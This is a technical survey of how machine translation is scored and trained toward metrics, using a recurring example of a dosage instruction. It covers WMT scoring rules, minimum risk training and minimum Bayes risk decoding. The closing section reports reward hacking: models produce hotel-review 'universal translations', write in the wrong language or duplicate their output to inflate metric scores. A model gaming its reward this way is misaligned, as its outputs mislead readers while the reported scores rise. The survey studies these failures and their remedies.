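| WMT 2026, conversion rule | 2.5 | 10 | no such grade | 4 | 10% |

The last column compares the penalty for a reversed dose limit with 25 points in the first two schemes and with 100 points in the third. The 2026 rule gives the reversal the smallest penalty by either measure.

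The human ratings are less rigid. In 2025, evaluators used Error Span Annotation for 14 of the 16 language pairs, marking the errors and then setting a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). WMT describes its 2026 ratings similarly, as direct assessments that evaluators make after marking errors. An evaluator can therefore give 5 out of 100 to a translation with a single wrong unit.

Lavie and colleagues illustrate their tasks with an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian", which a system has translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". They give the translation an example score of 25. If "I" and "Spanish" both count as major errors, it would score 80 under the 2026 conversion rule. The example is invented, but it shows how much a sum of penalties can differ from a reader's overall judgment, which depends on whether the sentence still serves its purpose.

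### Adding points or applying a veto

If a metric adds up penalties, no fixed penalty for a serious error is high enough for texts of every length, because enough small errors can always outweigh it. Suppose one system translates a 100-segment leaflet perfectly except for a reversed dose limit, and another makes one small style error in each of ten segments. On the 2025 scale, the first system loses 5 points and the second loses 10, so the translation with the dangerous error ranks higher. Raising the penalty for a critical error to 11 would reverse this ranking, but a translation with twelve style errors would still rank below the one with the reversed dose limit.

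A veto removes this problem because a text with one disqualifying error fails, whatever its other merits. In 2026, WMT introduced a similar task, in which systems must label each segment as free of errors or not. The aim is to find segments that a publisher could use without a human check.

But this veto applies to every kind of error, so a segment fails for a misplaced comma as well as for a reversed dose limit. In the example, the first leaflet has 99 error-free segments and the second has 90, so the dangerous one scores higher again. The veto suits its purpose as long as a person then reads the failed segments, because a reviewer who sees the reversed limit will correct it. For comparing translations, it needs to be restricted to critical errors, like the yes-or-no mark that Al Sharou and Specia asked their translators for. With that restriction, the first leaflet fails and the second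 passes.

Evaluation campaigns have good reasons to add points anyway. A veto gives the same score to a translation with one critical error as to one with ten, so the score doesn't improve until the last such error is gone. It also makes the score depend on a single judgement, which can be unreliable. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could pick out translations that a human evaluator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged translations that had scored below 10) with recall (the share of translations scoring below 10 that were flagged).

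For Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had written in the wrong variety of Arabic, a second human evaluator scored 98% and the best metrics 84%. For Russian, where such severe failures were rarer, the second evaluator scored only 13% and the best metrics 16%. These scores cover severe failures of any kind, so we can't use them to judge how well people agree about a reversed dose limit. Al Sharou and Specia's trained translators agreed much better about critical errors, which suggests that clear definitions would make a veto more practical.

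### Locating the error

Metrics that mark error spans could avoid some of these difficulties, because a reader can check a marked word. In 2025 they were not good at finding the errors. The best entry in Lavie and colleagues' evaluation, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B called GemSpanEval, had an average F1 of 13.5% against human evaluators' marks across 16 language pairs. It found only about a ninth of the text they had marked.

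Lavie and colleagues give the average for a second human evaluator as 47.5%, over the 14 pairs that had one, but the 14 individual scores they report average 40%. Four of those scores, for Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, are high because some systems had produced the wrong language, dialect or script, or text unrelated to the source, and evaluators often marked whole segments as wrong. On the other ten pairs, the second evaluator averages 27% and GemSpanEval 10%. Models were well behind people, but the people also disagreed about most of the marked text.

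Part of the problem is that WMT computed these scores by counting characters, so a long error weighed more than a short one. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) argue in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that this is wrong in principle, because an error's severity in MQM does not depend on its length. They propose matching each marked span with at most one true error, computing the overlap for each pair, and averaging over the errors, so that each error counts once.

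Suppose a translation contains version (b), where the error is the single character "g", and also an awkward phrase of 40 characters. A system marks the awkward phrase exactly and misses the "g". Its recall is 40/41, or 98%, if we count characters, but 50% if we count each error once, as Perrella and colleagues do. WMT adopted their measure for 2026 and added severity weights of 0.25 for a minor error and 1 for a major one. The awkward phrase is a minor error and the "g" is a major one, so the weighted recall is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

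Perrella and colleagues also tested scoring methods by damaging the output of working systems and checking that the score fell. Some methods failed this test. If any overlap counts as a full match, a system can raise its score by marking longer stretches of text. If researchers compute F1 for each translation and then average, a system can raise its score by reporting no errors, since between 19% and 77% of the translations in the test sets had no marked errors and an empty answer gets full marks on those. Deleting some of a system's reported errors at random raised its score. One entry from 2025 ranked first of 13 with this averaging, and last when they pooled all the errors before computing the score.

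They recalculated the 2025 results for English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese translation using the pooled version of their measure. Qwen3 235B, an open model that they simply prompted to list errors, came first with an F1 of 22.4%.

They also compared models with people on older test sets that three evaluators had marked independently. One set of marks served as the standard for judging the models and the other two sets.

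| Test set | Two human evaluators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6% and 41.3% | 31.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5% and 30.0% | 29.9% (Qwen3 235B) |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7% and 38.2% | 32.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8% and 42.1% | 40.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The best models matched people in two of the four sets. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The scores also cover every kind of error, and people probably disagree more about awkward phrasing than about a lost negation. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would miss the error in (a) or (b).

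The error in version (a) raises another difficulty because it is a missing word, "not". An evaluator can mark "should take" as wrong, or mark nothing and report an omission. WMT's 2026 format has a separate field for omissions, in which a system enters "minor", "major" or nothing for the whole segment. But the published rules for converting entries into scores and error-free labels mention only marked spans. Taken literally, they would give version (a) 100 points and an error-free label if a system marked no spans and correctly reported the missing "not" as a major omission.

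## Sequence-level training in machine translation

Researchers designed metrics such as BLEU to judge finished translations, and between 2015 and 2021 they debated whether to train neural translation models on them too. In this training, the model writes complete translations, the metric scores them, and each step makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The metric's penalty for a missing "not" therefore affects what the model learns to write.

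### Two complaints about cross-entropy

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized cross-entropy training for two reasons. First, the model is always given the correct earlier words during training, but in use it has to continue from words it generated. It is therefore not trained to continue after a mistake, a problem they named exposure bias. Second, developers trained models on cross-entropy but evaluated them on BLEU.

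Exposure bias can't explain the missing "not" in version (a) of the dosage sentence. The model omits it right after "Most patients should", which matches the reference and is therefore a context it could have seen in training. Exposure bias may affect the next few words, though. After "Most patients should take", the model could still convey the correct meaning by writing "no more than 5 mg", but only if it has learned to keep using the source after departing from the reference.

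To answer both complaints, Ranzato and colleagues let the model sample its own sentence and used BLEU as the reward. For each word v in the vocabulary, the gradient of the loss is then

(reward − expected reward) × [p(v) − 1 if v is the sampled word, p(v) otherwise]

The part in square brackets is the cross-entropy gradient with the model's own word in place of the correct one. Training treats the sentence's words as correct if the sentence scores better than expected, and pushes the model away from them if it scores worse.

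An untrained model almost never samples a sentence that gets a high reward, and this method failed to learn from random initialization. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained with cross-entropy first, then used the reward for only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it back to the beginning. BLEU for German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

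Much of that gain may have come from training the model on its own output rather than from optimizing the metric. A simpler method, which sometimes feeds the model its own earlier words but keeps the word-by-word loss, reached 20.12. But on writing news headlines, the simpler method did worse than plain cross-entropy, while training with the reward did much better.

The headline-generation experiments also showed an early problem with training on rewards. A model trained on ROUGE, an overlap metric for summaries, improved on ROUGE but scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the model trained with cross-entropy. One news story said that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. The reward-trained model's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", stating the condition as a fact.

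### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, scored many translations of each sentence instead of one. Minimum risk training lowers the expected cost of the model's own output:

risk = Σ P(y) × cost(y)

Here P(y) is the probability that the model gives to translation y, the cost is usually 1 minus BLEU, and the sum covers every possible translation. Nobody can compute that sum, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidates per sentence and replaced P with a distribution over those candidates alone:

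Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

The exponent α controls how much a candidate's probability affects its weight. The paper's value of 0.005 makes the weights almost equal, so a candidate 100 times as probable as another gets only 1.02 times the weight.

The gradient with respect to the log-probability of a candidate is

α × Q(y) × [cost(y) − average cost]

where the average is weighted by Q. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises candidates that cost less than the average and lowers those that cost more. The cost enters only as a number, which means that any metric will do, including one like BLEU that has no gradient of its own.

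### The dosage sentence under BLEU

Suppose the model samples versions (a), (d) and (e) of the dosage sentence, all equally likely. Their BLEU scores of 0.74, 0.77 and 0 give the following losses, which average about 0.50.

| Candidate | Cost | Cost minus average | Training makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "not" dropped | 0.26 | −0.24 | more probable |
| (d) "per" becomes "each" | 0.23 | −0.27 | more probable |
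| (e) correct paraphrase | 1.00 | +0.50 | less probable |

Training raises the probability of the sentence that tells patients to exceed the limit almost as strongly as it raises that of the harmless synonym, and it lowers the probability of the correct paraphrase. With the add-one smoothing common in these experiments, the losses are about 0.24 for the sentence that tells patients to exceed the limit, 0.21 for the synonym and 0.84 for the paraphrase, and all three probabilities move in the same directions as without smoothing.

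The result depends on the other candidates. If the model also samples the reference, which has zero loss, the average loss falls to 0.37 and the probability of version (a) still rises. Without the paraphrase, the pool would contain only the reference, (a) and (d), with an average loss of 0.16. Training would then lower the probability of (a), but it would also lower that of the harmless (d), about two-thirds as strongly.

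Because the score belongs to the whole sentence, every token of a candidate gets the same multiplier, but comparing candidates can still locate an error. If the pool holds only the reference and version (a), equally weighted, one is as far above the average score as the other is below it, so their effects on the shared opening, "Most patients should", cancel exactly. At the fourth position, training raises the logit of "not", lowers that of "take" by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Cross-entropy would also have lowered the logit of "never". Locating the error this way requires that the model happen to sample two sentences that differ at the word that matters and that the metric rank them correctly.

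### Gains in BLEU and in human ratings

Shen and colleagues reported the largest gains, 5 to 7 BLEU points on five Chinese–English test sets. Their gains for translation into French and German were about 1.5 points. They suggest that the Chinese gains were larger because the Chinese data had four references per sentence and because Chinese is more distant from English. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system produced which. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and cross-entropy in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%, respectively.

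The effect on BLEU depended heavily on which metric was used as the loss. With BLEU as the loss, BLEU on the Chinese–English validation set rose from 30.48 to 36.71. With TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, BLEU fell slightly to 30.14.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much larger system that also combined the two kinds of training. Google trained the model with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then added a reward for whole sentences, minus the average reward of 15 samples. Later reinforcement learning for general language models uses similar group averages. BLEU on an English–French development set rose from 31.4 to 32.2. The reward also made the model less likely to skip parts of the source, so a separate penalty for incomplete translations helped much less.

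Human raters, who scored translations from 0 to 6, saw hardly any improvement. The paper gives three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match perceived quality. The first two could explain the result without the third. The gain was under one BLEU point, whereas Shen's group, whose evaluators did notice an improvement, had gained at least five.

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared expected risk with four other sequence-level losses, each mixed with a token-level loss, to test whether the choice of formula mattered. Some were margin losses, which require the model to score its best candidate above the others by an amount that depends on the difference in cost. Between versions (d) and (a), that difference would be only 0.03. On German–English, models trained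 with the five losses scored between 32.55 and 32.84 BLEU, with expected risk the highest, compared with 32.23 for cross-entropy with label smoothing.

In a version of the experiment with fewer candidates, expected risk alone scored 32.45, and mixing in 30% token-level loss raised the score to 32.85. Edunov and colleagues also found that the gain depends heavily on the starting point, as the last three rows of this table show.

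| Experiment | Token-level training | With sequence-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, German–English | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Shen and colleagues, Chinese–English (2003 test set) | 33.73 | 40.93 |
| Shen and colleagues, English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| Shen and colleagues, English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 |
| Edunov and colleagues, German–English, older network | 23.93 | 26.68 |
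| Edunov and colleagues, German–English, newer network | 32.23 | 32.84 |
| Edunov and colleagues, English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 |

On the same task, the older network gained 2.75 BLEU points and the newer one gained 0.61. Changing the network raised BLEU far more than changing the loss did.

### Rewarding similar meaning

By 2019, BLEU itself seemed the likely problem. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting et al., 2019) replaced it with SimiLe, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to the reference. SimiLe averages the embeddings of the words in each sentence and compares the two averages, using embeddings learned from 17 million pairs of paraphrases. It also penalizes differences in length.

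"Beyond BLEU" (Wieting et al., 2019) trained systems to translate from Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. Training on SimiLe, a measure of semantic similarity with a length penalty, raised BLEU scores more than training on BLEU did, for all four languages. One reason is that BLEU often gives different candidate translations the same score. This happened in about 15% of the pairs compared, but in only 1% with SimiLe.

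Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the content of the reference.

| Source language | Cross-entropy | Trained on BLEU | Trained on SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU in all four languages and lowered the human rating in three. The drops are small, and Wieting and colleagues do not report them as significant. All the systems were also poor, since a rating of 1 means the topic is right but the meaning is different. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raising BLEU can fail to help readers than that it harms them.

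BLEU can score a translation that reverses the reference's meaning above one that preserves it. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll.", the BLEU-trained system wrote "None of this takes a toll", and the SimiLe-trained system wrote "All of this is certain to take its toll". The reversed sentence scored 26 on BLEU and the correct one scored 19. On the similarity measure, they scored 55 and 77.

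It would probably do worse on version (a). An average ignores word order, and leaving out "not" removes only one of its twelve items, so the two averages should stay close unless the embedding for "not" contains unusually large values. Wieting and colleagues didn't test negation separately, but they found that models trained with SimiLe produced numbers more accurately than models trained with BLEU, by about 1.5 points of F1 on average.

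### Assigning the score to particular words

*Learning Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models from Weak Feedback with Bipolar Ramp Loss* (Jehl, Lawrence and Riezler, 2019) describes a method that chooses two probable outputs, one with a high score and one with a low score, and makes the first more probable and the second less so. The token-level version directly picks out the words responsible for the difference by ignoring words that occur in both outputs. If the high-scoring output is the dosage reference and the low-scoring one is version (a), training adjusts only the word "not".

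The metric still determines which outputs form the good and bad pair. If the candidates are (a), (d) and (e), BLEU selects (d) as the good output and the correct paraphrase (e) as the bad one. Both outputs contain "not", so training does not target that word and discourages "exceed" instead.

For German–English translation with references, the gains were small. Cross-entropy scored 31.99 BLEU, minimum risk training 32.17, the token-level version 32.33 and the whole-sentence version 32.44.

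Jehl and colleagues got much larger gains on a task with a stricter reward, translating questions about a map into database queries. A query earned 1 if it returned the right answer and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong symbol could reduce the reward to 0. F1 rose from 57.5% to 63.6% with minimum risk training, 69.0% with the whole-output version and 69.9% with the token-level one. Part of the gain came from new data, because the reward let them train on nearly 23,000 questions with known answers but no known queries. Still, of the experiments in this debate, this one comes closest to testing a reward that drops to zero over one word, and sequence-level training worked well with it.

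Under the strict reward, minimum risk training learned nothing when every sampled query was wrong, because it had no better output to favour. This happened in 37% of the cases examined. F1 rose by another 2.3 points when wrong queries received a reward of −1 instead of 0.

### Hallucination

The best evidence for the complaint about exposure bias came from hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Native German speakers judged whether each output was a hallucination.

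With cross-entropy and label smoothing, 33% of the translations of unfamiliar texts were hallucinations. Minimum risk training, again with 1 minus BLEU as the loss, reduced this to 26%. In models trained without label smoothing, it reduced the share from 35% to 29%. BLEU on medical texts did not change, so an ordinary test would not have shown the benefit.

One Koran verse is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The cross-entropy system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a stock warning from medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", which is nonsense but contains a garbled form of the German word for "deniers". Wang and Sennrich prefer the second output, and for safety they are surely right, because a reader can see the error.

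For the first few words, the cross-entropy model gave clearly higher probabilities to the words of the correct translation than to those of a random medical sentence of the same length. For later words, the probabilities were about equal, so once a hallucination had begun, the source did not steer the model back to the correct translation. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later words.

This fits exposure bias well, but the experiment can't isolate it because minimum risk training changes both the context the model trains on and the score it optimizes. BLEU is also well suited to catching this kind of error, since an unrelated sentence shares few word sequences with the reference and gets a loss of nearly 1, compared with 0.26 for version (a).

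### Did the reward matter?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the gains had little to do with the reward. They trained a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

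Their explanation is that training made the model's distribution more peaked. A model mostly samples words that already have a high probability, and a positive reward raises the probability of whatever it samples. This helps when the right word is already the most probable. Suppose the correct next word is "not". If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "take" 0.3, sharpening the distribution makes it more likely to keep the negation, but if those probabilities are swapped, sharpening makes it more likely to drop it.

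They also simulated the choice of a single word, starting from a real system's probabilities. The best word rose to first place within 100,000 steps only if it started in second. When the real system did not already rank the best word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. These results are less discouraging for negation than for translation in general, since a model that drops a "not" will often have ranked it second.

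Choshen and colleagues added the theoretical objection that minimum risk training compares candidates only with the rest of their sample, so it can converge to the wrong parameter value. In a one-parameter example they constructed, expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but training converges to about 0.295.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They repeated the test with a constant reward in two settings. In the first, they took a system trained on talks and trained it further on the same talks. In the second, they adapted a system trained on different texts to the talks. The table gives BLEU scores.

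| Further training | Familiar texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | not tested | 29.38 |

The constant reward brought no improvement in either setting, although on the new texts it made the distribution more peaked than any other method. Subtracting the average reward helped because it lets training push the model away from bad outputs as well as towards good ones. Minimum risk training does this automatically, which may be why it works despite the theoretical objection.

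Kiegeland and Kreutzer make the stronger case that rewards can teach a model something new. On familiar texts, the disputed gain is half a BLEU point, and they suggest that such small gains might explain the surprising result with a constant reward. However, plain cross-entropy on reference translations beat every reward in their table, which supports the other side. Rewards are therefore most useful when someone can score a translation but nobody has written a correct one.

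Their reply makes the choice of metric more important. BLEU scores version (a) higher than a correct paraphrase, and because the reward does influence the model, the model can learn to favor version (a) too.

### What was left to the metric

Expected risk can distinguish the two models that cross-entropy scored equally in the earlier example. One gave a probability of 0.3 to the reversed version (a), and the other gave the same probability to the correct paraphrase (e). If the models are otherwise alike and BLEU is used as the cost, the dangerous model has the lower expected risk, because (a) adds 0.08 and (e) adds 0.30.

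The formula does not require this. With a cost of 1 for (a) and 0 for (d) and (e), the average cost over the three candidates is 0.33, and training lowers the probability of the reversed sentence and raises the probability of both correct ones. The experiments of 2015 to 2021 had no metric that assigned costs like these, and the learned metrics that researchers later used as rewards did so only partly.

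Even with a perfect metric, sequence-level training can only penalise errors that the model samples. Suppose a model drops the "not" from a sentence once in a hundred attempts. A pool of 4 samples, the number that Wang and Sennrich used, will contain the error 4% of the time, a pool of 16 will contain it 15% of the time, and a pool of 100 will contain it 63% of the time. Edunov and colleagues got better BLEU scores by using the model's most probable outputs instead of random samples, but those are even less likely to include a rare error. When every candidate keeps the "not", comparing them provides no training signal for keeping it. Cross-entropy still slightly raises the probability of "not" every time the reference contains one, which is a good reason to keep some token-level loss in the mixture.

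## What happens when translations are optimised toward a learned metric

Learned metrics such as COMET can give a high score to a correct paraphrase that BLEU scores at zero, which makes them attractive targets for optimisation. Researchers have used them to choose among a model's finished translations and as rewards in training. In both cases, searching for high scores also turns up translations that the metric overrates.

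### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The usual way to get a translation from a model is to look for the most probable string. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the model instead samples a pool of translations, a metric compares each one with all the others, and the one with the best average score wins. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the rule in a form equivalent to

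chosen translation = the h with the highest average of u(h, s)

where u is the metric and the average runs over every sample s in the pool. The samples stand in for the missing reference.

Minimum risk training lowers the same kind of expected loss by changing the model, whereas this method changes only which output the reader gets. It could weight mistakes by their severity, which cross-entropy does not do, but only if the metric measures severity.

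Suppose the source of the dosage sentence is hard to read. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to version (a), which is missing "not", and 0.2 each to three correct translations: the reference, version (e), and "For most patients, the daily limit is 5 mg." The correct meaning has 60% of the probability, but it is split between three wordings, so choosing the most likely string produces the reversed meaning.

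Now suppose a metric gives 1 to identical strings, 0.95 to version (a) and the reference, which differ by one word, and 0.7 to every other pair. The average scores of those two candidates are

version (a): 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.87

reference: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

The reversal still ranks first, and the reference ranks second only because it looks so much like the reversal. A metric sensitive to negation might give 0.1 to any two strings with opposite meanings and score the other pairs as before.

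| Candidate | Probability | Average, first metric | Average, negation-sensitive metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "not" dropped | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| (e) correct paraphrase | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| "For most patients, the daily limit is 5 mg." | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

With this metric, any of the three correct strings beats the reversal. If a metric gives a score of p to a pair of correct wordings and s to a correct wording paired with a reversed one, a correct string wins here whenever s is below 2p − 1. This means the metric must deduct more than twice as much for the reversal as for a harmless change of wording. The factor of two comes from the probabilities in this example, but in any pool where the correct meaning appears in several wordings, a metric that deducts a lot for paraphrases needs to deduct even more for reversals.

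### Wrong numbers

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for errors that COMET barely penalises. They trained two ordinary transformers, one for each direction between German and English, and sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They removed duplicates so that a translation couldn't be chosen just because the model had repeated it. Then they chose translations from the same pools using each of four metrics: BLEU, chrF++ (which compares sequences of characters and words) and two versions of COMET.

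In one source sentence, a musician left his band in 1970. The translation selected using COMET had 1980, although most of the samples had the right year. To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each source and translation automatically, then checked the mismatches by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of the numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, which was trained on overall quality ratings, and 16.6% with the 2021 version, which was trained on MQM scores. An ordinary search for a probable translation preserved the numbers more reliably than selection with any of the four metrics.

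To find the cause, they made single changes to the human reference and recorded how far its average score against the samples fell. On the 2020 version's scale, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Swapping the reference for a second human translation changed a sentence's score by 0.111 on average, in either direction. A wrong number therefore lowered the score by only about a third of the typical difference between two good translations, and wording that COMET scored higher could easily offset it. Changing a number still lowered the score far less than changing a noun when human translations replaced the samples, so poor samples were not the main problem.

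To make COMET more sensitive to errors in numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained the 2020 version on its original data, about 640,000 rated translations, plus about 61,000 translations with a damaged number or name. They lowered the human rating of each damaged translation by a fixed amount. Deducting 0.2 standard deviations helped slightly, and deducting 0.5 helped more. With a deduction of 0.8, COMET was more sensitive to several kinds of damage than to a changed noun, but its sensitivity to a single wrong digit was still weak.

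Choosing translations with this last version raised the agreement between the numbers in the source and translation (measured with F1) from 90.3% to 92.7% for German–English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English–German. Choosing them with BLEU had given 93.9% and 91.4%.

They suspect that the cause is the language model inside COMET, which learned its representations of text before it was trained on ratings. If it represents 1970 and 1980 almost identically, the rest of the network has little information to distinguish them, and training on a lower rating for the wrong year can't change that much. Adding even more damaged examples brought no improvement, which fits this explanation. BLEU avoids the problem because it compares the digits themselves. Learned metrics don't always have this weakness, since xCOMET later detected nearly all the changed numbers in its own test.

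The study is weaker evidence about negation, because Amrhein and Sennrich noticed some reversed meanings among the chosen translations but didn't count them. The percentages also describe the metrics rather than the error rate of a good translation system, because the metrics chose from random samples from small models, which contain many wrong numbers.

### Higher scores and lower accuracy

The problem persists with a stronger translation model. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, then a current Google model. They chose among the translations using one metric at a time, such as MetricX, xCOMET or COMET-22, and had people mark the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

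Other neural metrics generally scored the chosen translations above the greedy ones, but human raters saw no general improvement. In four combinations of metric and language pair, they found the chosen translations significantly worse. Fluency mostly improved in languages with plenty of training data, while accuracy fell in most language pairs. Using one neural metric to choose translations and another to evaluate them did not reveal the problem, because neural metrics tend to overrate the same translations.

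In one Chinese text, a seller was asked whether an online order had been sent, replied "not yet" and promised to ship it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly. Selecting by MetricX or by xCOMET gave a translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. A human rater deducted 10 points from that translation for accuracy, while xCOMET gave it a perfect score.

COMET-22 scored that translation below the greedy one. Kovacs and colleagues found that combining metrics helps because different metrics make different mistakes. The researchers ranked the 128 samples separately by each metric and picked the sample with the best average rank. Human raters judged the best of these combinations significantly better than greedy decoding. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A combination also can't catch an error that all its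 metrics miss, and most learned metrics have been trained on similar human ratings.

Soetedjo and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that the metric used to choose translations tends to gain the most. In English–German translation with a small model, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 75.1 to 83.1 and lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 22.7. They call this overfitting, but that may be too strong here, since the four other metrics they tried also rose.

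The proposed remedy treats the table of scores between samples as a noisy signal and keeps only its strongest patterns before averaging. This should help with erratic scores, but it seems unlikely to help with version (a), because a metric that always gives a dropped "not" 0.95 produces a consistent pattern, which the filtering would keep.

### Universal translations

When a metric is used only to choose among samples, the result can be no worse than the worst translation in the pool. Training on the metric is riskier because each step moves the model further towards whatever the metric rewards, including texts the model would never have produced before.

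In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models first with cross-entropy and then with minimum risk training, using a different metric each time. One was BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings and compares a translation only with the reference. In English–German training, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model learned to translate all sorts of sentences as a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff. Two almost identical versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

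Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations, because BLEURT scores them highly whatever the reference is. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, the hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce one. Yan and colleagues think that related text in BLEURT's own training data made it score such reviews too generously. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probabilities that a language model assigns to it, gave high scores to long repetitions of "Mallorca!". However, optimising toward BLEURT worked well for translation into English, and optimising toward COMET stayed stable in all six translation directions they tested.

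Mixing the reward with cross-entropy on the references prevented the collapse, and worked best when cross-entropy made up 40% or 60% of the loss. A model that writes the hotel review everywhere gives the real references almost no probability, so its cross-entropy is very high. Combining BLEURT with a second metric also worked. Both remedies offer much less protection against a lost "not" than against a failure as gross as the hotel review. Losing the word adds little to the cross-entropy if the model still gives it a fair probability, and a second learned metric may also penalise the error too lightly.

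### Reward hacking in newer systems

Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It is a known problem in training general language models, where a reward model scores the outputs. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are largely the same tool with the same weaknesses, although researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. Recent work on translation supports the comparison.

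Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a reward model for Chinese–English video subtitles. It distinguished strong translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by a small Qwen model with 99.5% accuracy. They then trained the Qwen model on the reward model's scores. The reward kept rising, but the Qwen model ended up worse than one fine-tuned directly on the strong translations, and it began to translate lines that weren't in the source. As judged by GPT-4o, its translations first got closer to the strong ones and then fell further behind.

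The high accuracy was misleading because Li and colleagues had measured it on the translator's output before training. Once training changed how the translator wrote, the reward model had to judge translations unlike any it had learned from. They retrained the reward model repeatedly on the translator's latest output and had it predict a BLEU score as well, which ties the reward more closely to the wording. They report clear improvements. For subtitles, however, GPT-4o both wrote the target translations and served as one of the judges, which may have favoured models that imitate it.

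Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained models without any reference translations, mainly to improve translation between less common languages. Their reward was MetricX in its quality estimation mode, which compares the translation only with the source. The results included several kinds of cheating:

- One model, asked for Chinese, wrote a good translation in Korean. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%.
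- Some outputs paraphrased the English source in English, which MetricX also scored well.
- A very small model wrote its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also work with a reference, and it apparently took the second copy for one.

To stop this, Liu and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For other outputs, they added a score for word alignment:

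reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment F1

The MetricX score runs from −25 to 0. For the alignment score, a separate model pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, and the F1 is high if few words on either side are left unpaired. The language check alone cut the wrong-language rate to 4%, but the translations were still about a quarter longer than the references. Adding the alignment score brought them close to the references in length and raised an overlap score similar to BLEU from 12–14 points to 18–21. xCOMET scored the longer translations slightly higher. In a blind comparison for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, people preferred the new model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

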